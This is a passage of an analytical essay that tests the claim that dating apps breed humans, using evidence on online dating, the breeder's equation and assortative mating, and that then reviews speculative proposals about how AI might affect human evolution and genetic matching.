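A survey of current couples also leaves out those who have already split up. Suppose half of all new couples are badly suited, however they met, and separate within five years. Couples who met offline ten years ago will then be happier on average than couples who met online last year, even though both groups began equally well suited. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing relationships of the same length.

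Studies that better account for differences between people find a weaker link between meeting online and having relationship problems. When Hwang and colleagues compared relationships of the same person, those that began online were not significantly more likely to break up. Tinder's arrival at colleges did not clearly change the share of students with relationship problems. In Potarca's Swiss survey, there was little evidence that couples who met through apps were less satisfied. On this evidence, how a couple met probably makes little difference to how well they get on, although none of these studies can rule out a small effect.

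Dating apps may also affect couples who met elsewhere. Hwang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jung and Lusher, who also used data on Google searches for Tinder and found no effect on marriage rates but an increase in divorce and separation. One possible reason is that unhappy spouses are more willing to leave when new partners are easy to find. This could happen even if relationships that begin on Tinder last as long as any others.

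### Whether any study isolates the algorithm

None of these studies isolates the effect of a matching algorithm on lasting couples. The surveys compare people who met online with people who did not, and the college study measures the effect of introducing a whole app. OkCupid changed only the score that users saw and counted messages only up to the fourth. The Houston trial came closest because it changed only how the platform selected profiles, but it did not follow couples.

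Randomly assigning individual users to different algorithms would not fully solve the problem, because users in the same city compete for the same people. Suppose the new algorithm introduces Nadia to Ben, who would have met Priya under the old one. Nadia gains a partner and Priya loses one, so the new algorithm looks better by two people even though the number of couples is the same. Researchers can largely avoid this by assigning each city to a single algorithm, but they need many cities to be sure the algorithm made the difference.

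## Whether dating apps breed humans: the argument premise by premise

Even a trial across many cities would only show which couples an algorithm brings together, but the claim that dating apps breed humans is about those couples' children and what they inherit. The claim appears in *More selective breeding, er I mean*, a 2019 post on the blog Zona-M by the technology writer Marco Fioretti, which quotes an essay describing a "machine-directed, mildly eugenic breeding program courtesy of online dating". Fioretti credits the passage only to "notes about (digital) artefacts", and web searches for its wording found neither the original nor its author.

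The unknown essayist supports the claim by asserting that couples of very different heights and couples who were childhood sweethearts are both far less common than they used to be.

### Height gaps and childhood sweethearts

Partners' heights tend to be weakly correlated. *Assortative Mating and Linkage Disequilibrium* cites correlations of 0.21 and 0.26 from two samples of couples. *Genetic and environmental contribution to phenotypic resemblance between Iranian couples* found a correlation of 0.248 among 2,315 couples in Tehran.

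These figures can't show whether there is a trend, but they help gauge the size of the change the essayist claims. Suppose men are 13 cm taller than women on average, and height has a standard deviation of 7 cm within each sex. With a correlation of 0.2 between partners' heights, the man is at least 25 cm taller in about 9% of couples. The correlation would have to rise to about 0.5 to halve that share, well above any of the measured values. Many of the couples in these samples probably met before dating apps existed, so a recent change is still possible. Researchers would have to compare the heights of couples who met in different years to find one.

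The claim about childhood sweethearts is more plausible. Danielsbacka, Tanskanen and Billari write in *Meeting online and family-related outcomes* (2020) that the internet has increasingly displaced school and work as a place to meet a partner. But later marriage would also make childhood sweethearts rarer, because people who marry at thirty have had longer to break up with someone they met at fifteen.

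Being childhood sweethearts is also part of a couple's history and not a trait their children can inherit. A decline in such couples would matter genetically only if it changed who had children, how many they had, or how genetically similar the parents were. The last is possible, since people who went to the same school often come from the same area.

Rice University evolutionary biologist Scott Solomon makes a more cautious prediction in the university's press release *Looking for love online may impact how humans evolve* (2019). He says online dating could affect human evolution because it removes smell from the first stage of choosing a partner. In his account, men judge attractiveness mostly by sight, while women also use smell, which helps them avoid men who are genetically too similar to them. He concludes that online dating gives men more of an evolutionary advantage.

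Solomon doesn't estimate the size of the effect. Nadia can't smell Ben through her phone, but she will have plenty of chances to before they have a child, so the app may only delay her use of smell. The biology is also uncertain. *Mate assessment based on physical characteristics* (Watkins, 2024) reviews more than thirty years of research on attraction and still finds reasons to be humble about the physiological mechanisms. Researchers could test Solomon's idea by checking whether couples who met online are more genetically similar than other couples.

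### What a breeding programme requires

In natural selection, genetic variants become more or less common because the people who carry them have more or fewer children. Sexual selection is natural selection through competition for mates and choice between them. Charles Darwin applied it to humans in 1871. Watkins notes that Darwin quoted the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who thought "the composition of the next generation" was at stake in love affairs. In artificial selection, also called selective breeding, a breeder affects which animals or plants reproduce.

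A farmer who wants woollier sheep lets the woolliest rams father most of the lambs, year after year. For dating apps to breed humans in a similar way, five things would have to be true:

1. Apps change who pairs with whom.
2. These changes affect who has children, or how many they have.
3. The people who have more children as a result differ from others in heritable traits.
4. The pressure continues in the same direction for generations.
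5. A selector is at work.

Apps clearly change some pairings, because most couples who meet online had been strangers and many would never have met otherwise. The links between those pairings and the traits of a population are much less certain.

### From matches to births

People who get more matches don't necessarily have more children. Suppose Emil has thirty partners through an app and uses contraception with all of them, while Farid meets one woman and has three children with her. Emil is more successful on the app, but only Farid passes on any genes. Similarly, the college students who had more sexual partners after Tinder arrived may have had no more children as a result.

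*What Happens When Dating Goes Online?* (Ershov, Fong and Yildirim, 2026) estimates how online dating affected marriage and divorce in American counties. A county with many single people may have both heavy app use and few marriages, without either causing the other. The researchers therefore used changes in online dating in counties 20 to 100 km away to predict changes in each county's own use. This method works if nearby users make an app more attractive to local people and don't affect local marriages in any other way.

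Ershov and colleagues found that between 2002 and 2013, a 1% increase in dating website use raised divorces by 0.5% and had no clear effect on marriages. Between 2017 and 2023, a 1% increase in mobile app use reduced marriages by 0.40% and divorces by 0.33%. If the mobile estimate held for large changes, doubling app use would cut marriages by about a quarter. That seems implausibly large, and they acknowledge that their method relies on strong assumptions. The mobile divorce result also conflicts with Jung and Lusher's finding that Tinder increased divorce.

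Marriages are only a rough guide to births, since many people have children without marrying. Danielsbacka and colleagues looked at births directly, using annual surveys of 8,177 Germans from 2009 to 2016. They compared people who had met their partner online with those who had met offline, and adjusted for differences such as age, education and personality.

| Years of birth | Intention to have a first child, if they met online | First births during the study, if they met online |
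|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | More common | No clear difference |
| 1981–1983 | No clear difference from the youngest group's pattern | No clear difference from the youngest group's pattern |
| 1971–1973 | No clear difference from the youngest group's pattern | More common |

The oldest group was 35 to 37 when the surveys began. At that age, finding a partner two years sooner could easily determine whether someone who wants a child has one. This is the best evidence here that online dating affects who becomes a parent, but it is weak because the estimate is imprecise and most people in the sample who met online did so through social networks or chat rooms, not dating services.

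The survey also shows how easy it is to confuse cause and effect. Childless people in the youngest group who already intended to have a child were later more likely to meet a new partner online. This fits Potarca's suggested explanation for her similar finding about Swiss women.

Selection occurs only if some kinds of people gain or lose more children than others, so an effect on the total number of births would not be enough to show it. A commentary from the Cato Institute mentions critics who fear that smartphones are reducing fertility to the point where humanity will "scroll its way out of existence". Suppose these critics are right about the decline, and tall and short people both have 10% fewer children. The next generation will be smaller, but the decline will not change its genes for height on average.

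### From traits to genes

Height is highly heritable. *The Genetic Correlation between Height and IQ* estimates that additive genetic differences account for 65% of the variation in height among men and 82% among women. The effects of these differences add up, so parents pass them on fairly predictably. Other factors in an app's ranking, such as how far away a user lives or whether she opened the app this evening, are probably much less heritable.

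People also choose partners on many traits at once, which weakens selection on each of them. Conroy-Beam and Buss (2016), in *How Are Mate Preferences Linked with Actual Mate Selection?*, simulated seven ways of choosing a partner. The one that best survived simulated evolution measured how far a candidate was from the chooser's ideal across 23 traits combined. A candidate could therefore fall short on any one trait and still be an excellent match overall. In three samples of real couples, people's partners were fairly close to their ideals by this measure.

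If a person's appeal is the sum of 16 unrelated traits with equal weight, selection that raises appeal by one standard deviation raises each trait by only a quarter of a standard deviation. So an app could strongly favour appealing people and still have little effect on any one trait, such as height.

Selection on a trait may also have little effect on the genes behind it. *The Bell Curve Revisited* reports that Americans with less schooling have more children, but notes that this changes the population's genetic make-up only if people with different genes also differ in how many children they have. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* cites a study of people in Wisconsin in which both men and women with more education had fewer children, but a genetic predisposition for education reduced that number only among men.

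### The breeder's equation

Breeders can predict the effect of selection with a short formula:

R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is the average trait value of the parents, weighted by how many children each has, minus the average of their whole generation. h² is the heritability of the trait, and R is the change in the average from one generation to the next. If a farmer breeds only from sheep that weigh 10 kg more than the flock's average, and the heritability of weight is 0.3, the next generation will be about 3 kg heavier on average.

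Nobody has measured S for a dating app, so these figures are assumptions. Suppose 30% of parents met through apps, and the apps' ranking raises the average height of that group by 0.05 standard deviations by changing who becomes a parent. Then S = 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015. With a heritability of 0.8, R = 0.8 × 0.015 = 0.012 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is 7 cm, average height rises by about 0.8 mm per generation. With a heritability of 0.65, the estimate for men, it rises by about 0.7 mm.

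The effect would be larger if more couples met online. The Cato Institute's commentary cites a Stanford estimate that more than half of new American couples met online in 2021, including through forums and social media. If the share were 50% instead of 30%, the change would be 1.4 mm.

The assumed shift of 0.05 standard deviations requires a considerable difference in family size. The taller half of a population is, on average, about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean height, and the shorter half is the same distance below. To raise the average parent's height by 0.05 standard deviations, the taller half of app users would need to have about 13% more children than the shorter half.

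The average height of parents changes only if some people have more children and others fewer. Changing who pairs with whom is not enough. If Nadia has two children with Emil instead of Ben, and Ben has two with Priya instead of Nadia, the average stays the same.

The effects on men and women could also partly cancel out, because sons and daughters inherit from both parents. If ranking made fathers 0.10 standard deviations taller and mothers 0.05 shorter, the average shift would be 0.025. The Estonian study, like several earlier studies in other countries, found that selection on educational attainment, for example, ran in opposite directions in men and women.

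Apps also rely on the heights people report. *Dating and living alone*, a set of course notes, cites OkCupid's Christian Rudder as finding that people are about two inches shorter than their profiles say. This wouldn't matter if everybody added two inches, since the order would stay the same. But if short men exaggerate more, a filter for height will partly select men who exaggerate.

Extraversion may be a better candidate than height. Danielsbacka and colleagues cite earlier German research in which less extroverted people were more likely to have met their partner online. Some of them might otherwise have stayed single. If 3% of parents have children only because they met online, and these people are 0.3 standard deviations less extroverted than other parents, the selection differential (S) is −0.009. With an assumed heritability of 0.4, average extraversion would fall by about 0.004 standard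 deviations per generation. The selection would be real but extremely weak, and it would come from giving less extroverted people a way to meet, not from an app ranking them highly.

### Pairing like with like

Apps could also affect the next generation by making partners more alike. *Genetics and intelligence differences* gives typical correlations between partners of about 0.60 for years of education, 0.40 for intelligence, 0.20 for height and 0.10 for personality. Assortative mating doesn't change a trait's average by itself, but it increases the spread.

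Suppose two people are one standard deviation taller than average, two are one standard deviation shorter, each couple has two children, and the heritability of height is 0.8. If the tall people pair up and the short people pair up, the tall couple's children have an expected height 0.8 standard deviations above average, and the short couple's children 0.8 below. If each tall person pairs with a short one, all four children have an expected height equal to the average. The overall average is the same in both cases, but the children's heights vary more when people pair with someone of similar height.

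This happens because variants that increase height end up in the same children more often. Geneticists call this association linkage disequilibrium. *Assortative Mating and Linkage Disequilibrium* concludes that the association between two genes is small unless partners strongly resemble each other, but that small associations can add up when many genes affect a trait, as they do for height.

The growth in spread eventually stops. Let V be the variance (the square of the standard deviation) due to additive genetic differences, V₀ its value when people pair at random, and r the correlation between partners. With many genes, the next generation's variance is:

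next V = V × (1 + r × h²) / 2 + V₀ / 2

The first part comes from differences between couples. It is larger when partners resemble each other, because a tall parent's genes are then less likely to be offset by a short parent's. The second part comes from differences between siblings, who inherit different halves of their parents' genes. When V stops changing, it equals:

V = V₀ / (1 − r × h²)

Here h² is the final heritability, which depends on V. *Phenotypic covariance across the entire spectrum of relatedness* also describes a steady state that depends on the product of r and the final heritability. If V₀ is 0.80, r is 0.2 and the rest of the variance stays at 0.20, V rises to about 0.96 and heritability to about 0.83.

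| Generations of pairing by height (r = 0.2) | Additive variance | Standard deviation of height | Men at least 14 cm taller than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 7.0 cm | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.86 | 7.2 cm | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 7.3 cm | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 7.4 cm | 3.0% |
| Steady state | 0.96 | 7.5 cm | 3.2% |

Very short men become more common by the same amount. But apps don't cause most of this, because people were pairing by height long before apps existed. The effect of apps depends on how much they change the correlation between partners' heights. If they raised it from 0.20 to 0.25 among all couples, the standard deviation of men's height would eventually increase from 7.5 to 7.7 cm, and the share of men at least 14 cm taller than average would rise from 3.2% to 3.5%. If apps made partners less similar in height, the spread would shrink.

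The formula also assumes that people choose each other because of the trait. *Genetic determination of height-mediated mate choice* explains that the genetic consequences differ if partners are alike because they belong to the same ethnic or social group. For example, if an app pairs people from the same wealthy suburb, they may both be tall partly because they ate well as children, and the resemblance due to childhood diet would not increase the genetic spread.

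### Selection without a programme

Human populations are still evolving, with or without dating apps. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) calculated 33 polygenic scores for each of 409,629 British people of European descent. A polygenic score adds up many genetic variants, each weighted by its statistical association with a trait. The researchers then tested whether people with higher scores had more or fewer children than others born in the same year.

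Scores that predicted higher earnings, more education and better health also predicted fewer children. After weighting the sample to better represent the population, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found that 23 of the 33 scores were statistically significantly associated with number of children. Over the roughly thirty years between the oldest and youngest people in the sample, several average scores rose or fell by about 5% of a standard deviation. They caution that emigration and differences in who volunteered could have contributed to these changes. They also cite several studies that found selection in modern populations, including one by Kong and colleagues that used Icelandic data. Variants associated with more education are becoming less common, though the effects appear small.

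A shift in a polygenic score predicts a smaller shift in the trait. If a score accounts for a tenth of the variation in a trait, a change of 0.05 standard deviations in the score predicts a change of about 0.016 standard deviations in the trait, close to the 0.012 in the height example. If apps produced an effect of that size, researchers would have trouble separating it from selection already taking place.

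Most of the British participants had finished having children before Tinder existed, so dating apps can't explain the pattern. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui suggest an economic explanation. People who can earn more can better afford children, but they also lose more income if they take time off to raise them. In the researchers' model, the lost income matters more for people with low earnings, and the two effects roughly balance at higher incomes. This fits their finding that selection was strongest among people with less education and lower incomes. Educational attainment accounted for about a quarter of the typical score's association with the number of children.

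These results also make the word "eugenic" questionable. Fioretti complains that online dating works better for relatively affluent people. If it also helps them have more children, it works against the selection that Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui measured. Danielsbacka and colleagues mention one finding consistent with this, a link between broadband access and higher fertility among highly educated women aged 25 and over. But broadband may also help women combine work and children, so the link doesn't show that online dating is responsible.

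### Whether the pressure would last

An effect of 0.8 mm per generation would add up to about 8 mm over ten generations (roughly three centuries) if its direction never changed. If the direction were random each generation, the typical change over that period would be less than 3 mm. Swiping apps have existed for about half a generation, so nobody can have observed a lasting pressure from them yet.

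The short history of dating apps suggests that their selection pressure would not be consistent. Tinder said it had stopped relying on Elo scores within seven years of its launch. Ershov and colleagues found that dating websites made couples less similar in education, while mobile apps made them more likely to be of the same race. The finding on race conflicts with Hwang and colleagues' estimate that Tinder reduced same-race marriage. By contrast, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found that the associations between polygenic scores and number of children were similar in the participants' generation and their parents'.

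Users' own preferences could sustain the selection pressure for longer than any algorithm. If women have always liked tall men, each new app will probably learn this from their swipes. In that case the apps are continuing an old form of sexual selection, and their own contribution is only how much they strengthen or weaken it. *Genetic determination of height-mediated mate choice* implies that the height of the partner people choose is only about 4% heritable. Children therefore inherit little of their parents' taste in height, so a preference that an app favoured would not spread far this way.

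### Whether anyone is selecting

Selective breeding doesn't require a plan. In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin described "unconscious selection", in which people gradually change a breed merely by keeping their best animals. A dating company's lack of a genetic goal therefore doesn't rule out its breeding humans. Software that optimises for matches or revenue could in principle select for a heritable trait that happened to correlate with either.

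Dating apps cannot stop a man from having children the way a farmer can stop a ram from breeding, because a man whom every app ranks last can still meet someone at work. Users also decide for themselves whom to like, whom to meet and whether to have children. Fioretti's post is mostly about a woman who created fake male profiles on a dating site to study the women who were attracted to the kind of man she wanted. She then rewrote her own profile and married happily, and she and her husband did at least as much of the selecting as the software did.

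Some proposals more closely resemble literal breeding. In 2019 the geneticist George Church was working on a dating app that would compare users' DNA. According to a transcript from the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, quoted by Patheos, the app would screen out matches that would result in a child with an inherited disease. Forward Together's *Eugenics Is Influencing Dating Apps and Other Forms of Tech* (2019) objects that such plans come close to eugenics, which the advocacy group defines as an attempt to "improve" human genetics through selective breeding.

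Suppose one person in fifty carries a variant that causes a disease only in children who inherit it from both parents. With random pairing, both partners are carriers in one couple in 2,500, and each of their children has a one in four chance of the disease, so about one child in 10,000 has it. If everyone used Church's app and followed its recommendations, almost no children would have it. The variant itself would not become rarer, because carriers would have as many children as before with other partners. The app would still count as selective breeding because it would make an inherited disease rarer by affecting who had children with whom, even though it prevented nobody from becoming a parent.

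Governments could become selectors too. *State-Run Dating Apps* reports that states with birth rates too low to maintain their populations have started to take an interest in dating apps. But a state that only wants more births is not selecting for any trait.

For ordinary dating apps, only the premise about pairing is well established. Apps probably also affect whether some people have children, particularly those who start looking for a partner late, and some of the traits involved are heritable. Whether the software counts as a selector depends on how much control the word implies. The premise of steady pressure over generations has the least support, and without it there is no breeding programme. "Breeding" is therefore literally true only in the limited sense that apps help determine who has children with whom, and is a metaphor when used to describe what is happening to the human population.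 A dating company could test whether this is changing by checking whether the users its software favours have more children than similar users it doesn't favour.

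## Wider proposals about machines and human evolution

Dating software is only one of the machines that might affect who has children. For natural selection to occur, individuals must vary, their children must inherit some of that variation, and individuals with certain variants must have more children than others (differential reproduction). Three recent proposals about AI and human evolution each assume that at least one of these conditions holds.

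### Wolves, feeds and artificial companions

Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, compares the possible effects of everyday AI with the early domestication of dogs. In an article republished by Worldcrunch, he describes how Asian grey wolves began to hang around humans about 30,000 years ago. People chased away or killed the more reactive wolves, so genes for skittishness and aggression became rarer. People did not intend to create dogs, and Brooks suggests that AI could shape human brains and behaviour just as inadvertently.

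People had far more power over those wolves than software has over people. An essay on the website Human Progress defines domestication as control over reproduction, so it counts house cats as only partly domesticated. By that definition, the first camp wolves were not yet domesticated, and AI users are even further from being domesticated because they choose their own partners. The definition fits the AI models better, since companies decide which ones to copy and which to retire.

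Brooks set out his full argument in a 2024 paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?* According to Neuroscience News' *How AI Could Shape Human Evolution in Subtle Yet Profound Ways*, he treats AI like another species that people live alongside. In a mutualism, each species provides something the other needs, whereas a parasite benefits from its host and harms it. Brooks thinks one could see social media as having gone from mutualism to parasitism. The platforms began as a useful way to stay in touch, then took up so much attention that many users lack time for sleep and other people. If AI gets better at holding attention by stoking anger and encouraging people to compare themselves with others, it could affect who lives, dies and has children. In the best of his bleak scenarios, people evolve a stronger resistance to rage-bait.

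That would require susceptible people to have fewer children. Suppose the more susceptible half of the population has 2% fewer children than the other half, and susceptibility has a heritability of 0.4. By the breeder's equation, average susceptibility would fall by about 0.003 standard deviations per generation. Feeds would be very different long before anyone could detect this change.

Brooks also expects AI to take over more of our remembering. He says that writing and shared knowledge have already reduced how much each person needs to remember, and that human brains have shrunk over recent millennia as a result. He thinks they might shrink further, which would make birth safer for mothers and babies, and that people could still do remarkable things as long as they had access to AI.

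Anthropologists disagree about whether brains have shrunk recently, and the cause would be harder to establish than the shrinkage. People who never memorise phone numbers don't pass on worse memories to their children as a result. Storing information outside the brain could remove a disadvantage of having a smaller one, but brains probably wouldn't shrink much unless people with smaller brains also had more surviving children. Smaller heads could provide that advantage by making birth safer, although caesarean sections have presumably weakened it.

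His third case is "artificial intimacy", meaning technologies that imitate how people make friends and form close relationships. Humans have not evolved a social capacity for dealing with computers, so users treat a virtual friend as if it had feelings. Brooks writes in his abstract that AI friends and intimates are "likely already affecting mating success", but gives no data there. The claim is difficult to test. If people with AI companions are more often single, the companion may have replaced a partner, or they may have turned to it because they were single.

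Even the direction of any selection is unclear. Brooks suggests that our descendants may feel less lonely without human company and become more solitary. But if AI companions keep people from having children, people who find chatbots satisfying will leave fewer descendants, and later generations will contain more people who find chatbots boring. Humans would become genetically more solitary only if people content with little company had more children than everyone else. People could also become more solitary through habit and upbringing, without any genetic change.

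The paper also discusses dating apps and the criminal justice system. Prison may be the nearest human equivalent to chasing off a wolf, because a long sentence in someone's twenties can take away their chance to have children. Software that influences sentencing could therefore affect who becomes a parent, as judges' decisions always have.

Brooks acknowledges that these ideas are speculative and that there is a very strong possibility of being wrong. He notes that evolution can be hard to predict even for organisms under controlled conditions. He expects the genetic effects of AI to be small compared with its immediate effects on people's lives and culture. He still thinks the question is worth asking because AI engages traits that people cherish in each other, such as trust and friendship.

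Brooks's proposal involves traits that vary between people and are partly heritable, such as personality and susceptibility to mood disorders. He has to assume differential reproduction, meaning that AI causes people with some of these traits to have more children than others.

### A device that passes from parent to child

In Brooks's scenarios, selection still acts on individual people. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, asks whether a person and an AI device could together become a single unit of selection. Separate living things have combined into larger units before, as when single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms and when two microbes merged to form the complex cell from which plants and animals descend.

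Biologists have trouble explaining how such mergers begin. A group can evolve by natural selection only if it reproduces and its offspring resemble it, but reproduction is so complicated that it seems to be a product of natural selection itself. Rainey, of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, argues that a group's surroundings can supply these properties when the group lacks them. He calls this ecological scaffolding.

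He illustrates it with bacteria in a pond. They need oxygen, which is plentiful only at the surface, and they can stay there by clinging to reeds. The mat of cells on each reed eventually grows too heavy and sinks, and cells from another mat drift over and colonise the empty reed. The gaps between reeds keep the mats separate, and each new mat resembles the one its founding cells came from. In a sense the mats now reproduce, although the bacteria have no inherited programme for making new mats. Mats that last longer have more chances to found others, so cells that build durable mats become more common, even if those cells grow more slowly.

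Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell ran a laboratory experiment on the same principle. They used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. They put an equal mixture, which looks yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the 60 communities, took two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new ones, and discarded the rest. In one version they chose the 30 with the most even colour, and in the control they chose 30 at random.

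After 35 cycles, or ten weeks, every community in the control was green, because green cells grow faster. In the other version, the experimenters had kept the communities yellow.

Suppose, for illustration, that green cells outgrow red ones by 10% per cycle. Without selection for colour, an even mixture would have about 28 green cells for every red one after 35 cycles. In a single cycle, the green share would rise only from 50% to 52.4%. A random sample of 100 cells from an even mixture is typically about 5 percentage points off an even split, in either direction, so some new communities start with too many red cells. Growth brings these back towards yellow. The experimenters can cancel most of the drift towards green by choosing the most even half of the communities each cycle.

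The experiment shows that selection imposed from outside can preserve a property of a group even when this works against the group's faster-growing members. The experimenters had to keep the communities apart, copy them and choose among them. Rainey predicts that under continued selection the cells would evolve ways to maintain an even mixture without this help, for instance by sticking together. Mathematical models support this prediction, but the experiment did not demonstrate it. A direct test would be to wait until such a change seemed to have evolved, then choose communities at random and see whether they stayed yellow.

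For humans, Rainey imagines a law as the scaffold. It would require everybody to have an AI device, and parents to have its contents copied to their children's devices. Suppose Nadia's device has learned how to get her to see a doctor promptly, and her daughter's device starts with a copy. If families with such devices raise more children, the device's learned behaviour and the family's genes will become more common together. Rainey notes that something like this already happens when parents hand down phones with their apps and data. He thinks copying from only one parent would work best, by analogy with mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Biologists expect that if both parents passed on mitochondria, the resulting conflicts would harm offspring.

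The bacteria are poor evidence that such a law would have this effect. The experimenters wiped out half the communities every two days, while 35 human generations would take about a thousand years. Each bacterial community also came directly from its parent, but a phone's contents change constantly. If people replaced their phones every three years and each new phone kept 80% of what was particular to the old one, only 11% would remain after ten replacements, or roughly one generation. A company can also send the same update to everybody, which reduces the differences between families that selection would need.

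Rainey concedes that outside influence on the contents would be hard to avoid. In his worst case, a state or religious group forces everyone's devices to carry algorithms that promote its own goals.

Rainey also considers whether an AI device differs from a hammer, which can help its owner survive and whose design people pass on. He answers that AI learns from its user and responds immediately, so people and devices could come to depend on each other much faster. Religion seems a harder case for his argument. Parents pass it to their children, and it can affect how many children they have, but few biologists would call a family and its faith a new organism. If inheriting a device's contents is enough to make a person and the device one unit, Rainey needs to explain why inheriting beliefs doesn't do the same for a family and its faith.

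People vary and pass on their genes, and personalised devices vary too. It is mostly an assumption that what the devices have learned is reliably inherited, and that it causes some users to reproduce more than others. Rainey says phones already affect reproductive success, through partner choice and health among other things, but he doesn't measure the effect.

### Whether humans and AI could become one individual

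Rainey and Hochberg, in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), extend the argument from personal devices to AI in general, including recommender systems. They argue that as people and AI become more dependent on each other, the two could start to function as one individual that selection acts on as a whole. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* likens this to the ancient fusion of two microbes. According to a press release on the German science news service idw, the outcome will depend less on the technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship.

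In the comparison with microbes, one of the two gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, warns that humans could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate, and that having invented AI would not protect them.

Both microbes were already reproducing before they merged, whereas today's AI systems do not reproduce by themselves. Rainey says that large language models persist through retraining and updates without leaving descendants. They can change the conditions in which humans evolve, but a person and a language model do not have offspring together. For that to happen, he thinks, either AI systems would have to reproduce and evolve as lineages, or children would have to inherit AI from their parents, as in his device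 example.

Selection also has little variation to act on. If Nadia and Priya use the same model from the same company, their partnerships differ mainly in the women themselves and in what the company has stored about each. Millions of people share a handful of models, so a good model could spread to all of them without anyone having more children.

Rainey has become more cautious over time. In 2023 he called a merger of humans and AI devices "imminently realizable". In his 2025 draft of *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, he called the device example "deliberately simple" and "naive", though he dropped "naive" from its description in the published version. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says the paper does not predict that such a transition will happen.

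His most concrete new example is businesses. Firms already vary and compete, but they do not normally reproduce. If a firm stored its routines, training and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new site, recruit new staff and get a firm much like the first. The copied system would provide the inheritance that firms now lack, and a firm could reproduce even if its employees had no children. Competition could then change how firms work, and which staff they hire and keep, without changing human genes.

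Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, responds directly to Rainey and Hochberg. Shi presents the response as a supplement to their theory, not a criticism, and asks what would make a human and an AI a single thinking individual. Many biological collectives are units of selection without having a mind, and two partners could come to think together without reproducing together. Shi distinguishes five levels of integration:

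| Level | What it involves | Status, according to Shi |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | The person could stop using the AI without changing how they normally think | Current tools |
| Cognitive scaffolding | AI organises or retrieves information, but the person sets goals and judges results | Common today |
| Recurrent functional coupling | Person and AI develop lasting routines in which each regularly affects the other's next step | Emerging |
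| Partial informational integration | Shared records make the pair's future behaviour depend on its history | Possible with AI agents |
| Constitutive cognitive integration | Person and AI jointly maintain and revise memories that both use across many areas of life | Not established |

To place a pair at the top level, Shi would look for influence in both directions, not just heavy dependence. For example, Nadia might use her own memory of a holiday to correct the AI's record of it, and the record might later change how she remembers other events. Her navigation app is still only a scaffold, even though she may be unable to find her way without it. Finding influence in both directions would be evidence of shared thinking, but it would not show that Nadia's children inherit any of it.

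Other researchers doubt that human societies have produced new evolutionary individuals, even without AI. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, published in 2025, argues that human culture may have gone through major transitions, but none that produced such individuals. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue containing Rainey's 2023 paper, places that paper in a group it calls "more speculative" than the others.

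Researchers are also debating whether AI could evolve on its own, which is one of Rainey's routes to a merger between humans and AI. Three biologists and AI scholars warned of "Evolvable AI" in the journal PNAS. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry describes submitting a commentary to the journal against their arguments, and thinks that AI wants "nothing much". The dispute is about the danger from AI, but it also bears on the idea of a merger. If AI systems multiply only when companies choose to copy them, humans have no independent AI lineage to merge with.

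The combined human–AI individuals that Rainey and Hochberg imagine therefore show little variation at present and no inheritance. The idea that human–AI pairs, as distinct from people who happen to use AI, will reproduce at different rates is an assumption about the future.

### Matching people by their DNA

The biology behind digiD8, George Church's plan for DNA-based matching, is much better understood. The service would not match two carriers of the same recessive disease. A child gets such a disease only by inheriting a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. Carriers have one faulty copy and are usually healthy.

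A service that screened for many diseases would still leave its users plenty of choice. Suppose it covers 100 diseases, each caused by variants in a different gene that one person in fifty carries. The average user would carry variants for two of the diseases, so the service would hide only about 4% of candidates from her.

The screening would even help the variants persist, though only slightly. With one carrier in fifty, as in the earlier example, 10,000 children have about 200 copies of a variant between them. Nearly all are in healthy carriers, and the one child with the disease has two. If children with the disease never become parents, about 1% of the copies disappear each generation. If everybody used the service, no child would have the disease and this loss would stop. New mutations would also keep adding copies, so people would need the screening indefinitely.

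The benefit would depend on how many couples the service introduced. If it introduced a tenth of couples, and the rest met without regard to their genes, the number of affected children would fall by about a tenth. Couples who met elsewhere can already take a carrier test before trying for a baby. If both are carriers, they can use IVF and have a clinic test the embryos. Church's service would screen people earlier, before they became attached to each other.

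Forward Together made a charge of eugenics, a word associated with governments that sterilised people by force. Church did not propose that, and couples could ignore the service. But part of the objection still holds, because a company would decide which conditions to list, and people living with one of them could reasonably take the list as a judgement on their own lives. The same software could also filter for traits that are not diseases.

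Defenders of Church's idea can point to carrier screening that communities have organised for themselves. Dor Yeshorim, founded in New York in the 1980s, tests young people in Orthodox Jewish communities, usually before they start looking for a spouse. A prospective couple can then check whether they are genetically compatible, generally without learning either person's carrier status. Tay–Sachs, a recessive disease that typically kills in early childhood, was once much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Since screening began in the 1970s, several programmes, including Dor Yeshorim, have together reduced the number of affected children born to Jewish families in North America by more than 90%.

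This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks all genetic matching is coercive, but a weaker defence of a commercial app. Dor Yeshorim serves people who generally expect to marry and have children, and it tests for serious diseases within a community that broadly supports the practice. Many users of a dating app don't want children, or don't yet know whether they do, and would have to give a company their DNA to avoid a risk that may never arise. Church's plan attracted wide attention in 2019, but it is unclear whether digiD8 ever matched anyone.

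Variation and inheritance are well established for the diseases such a service would cover. The design changes only whom carriers have children with, so differential reproduction is not part of it. The main assumption is that enough people would use the service.

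## When it is wrong to shape what people want

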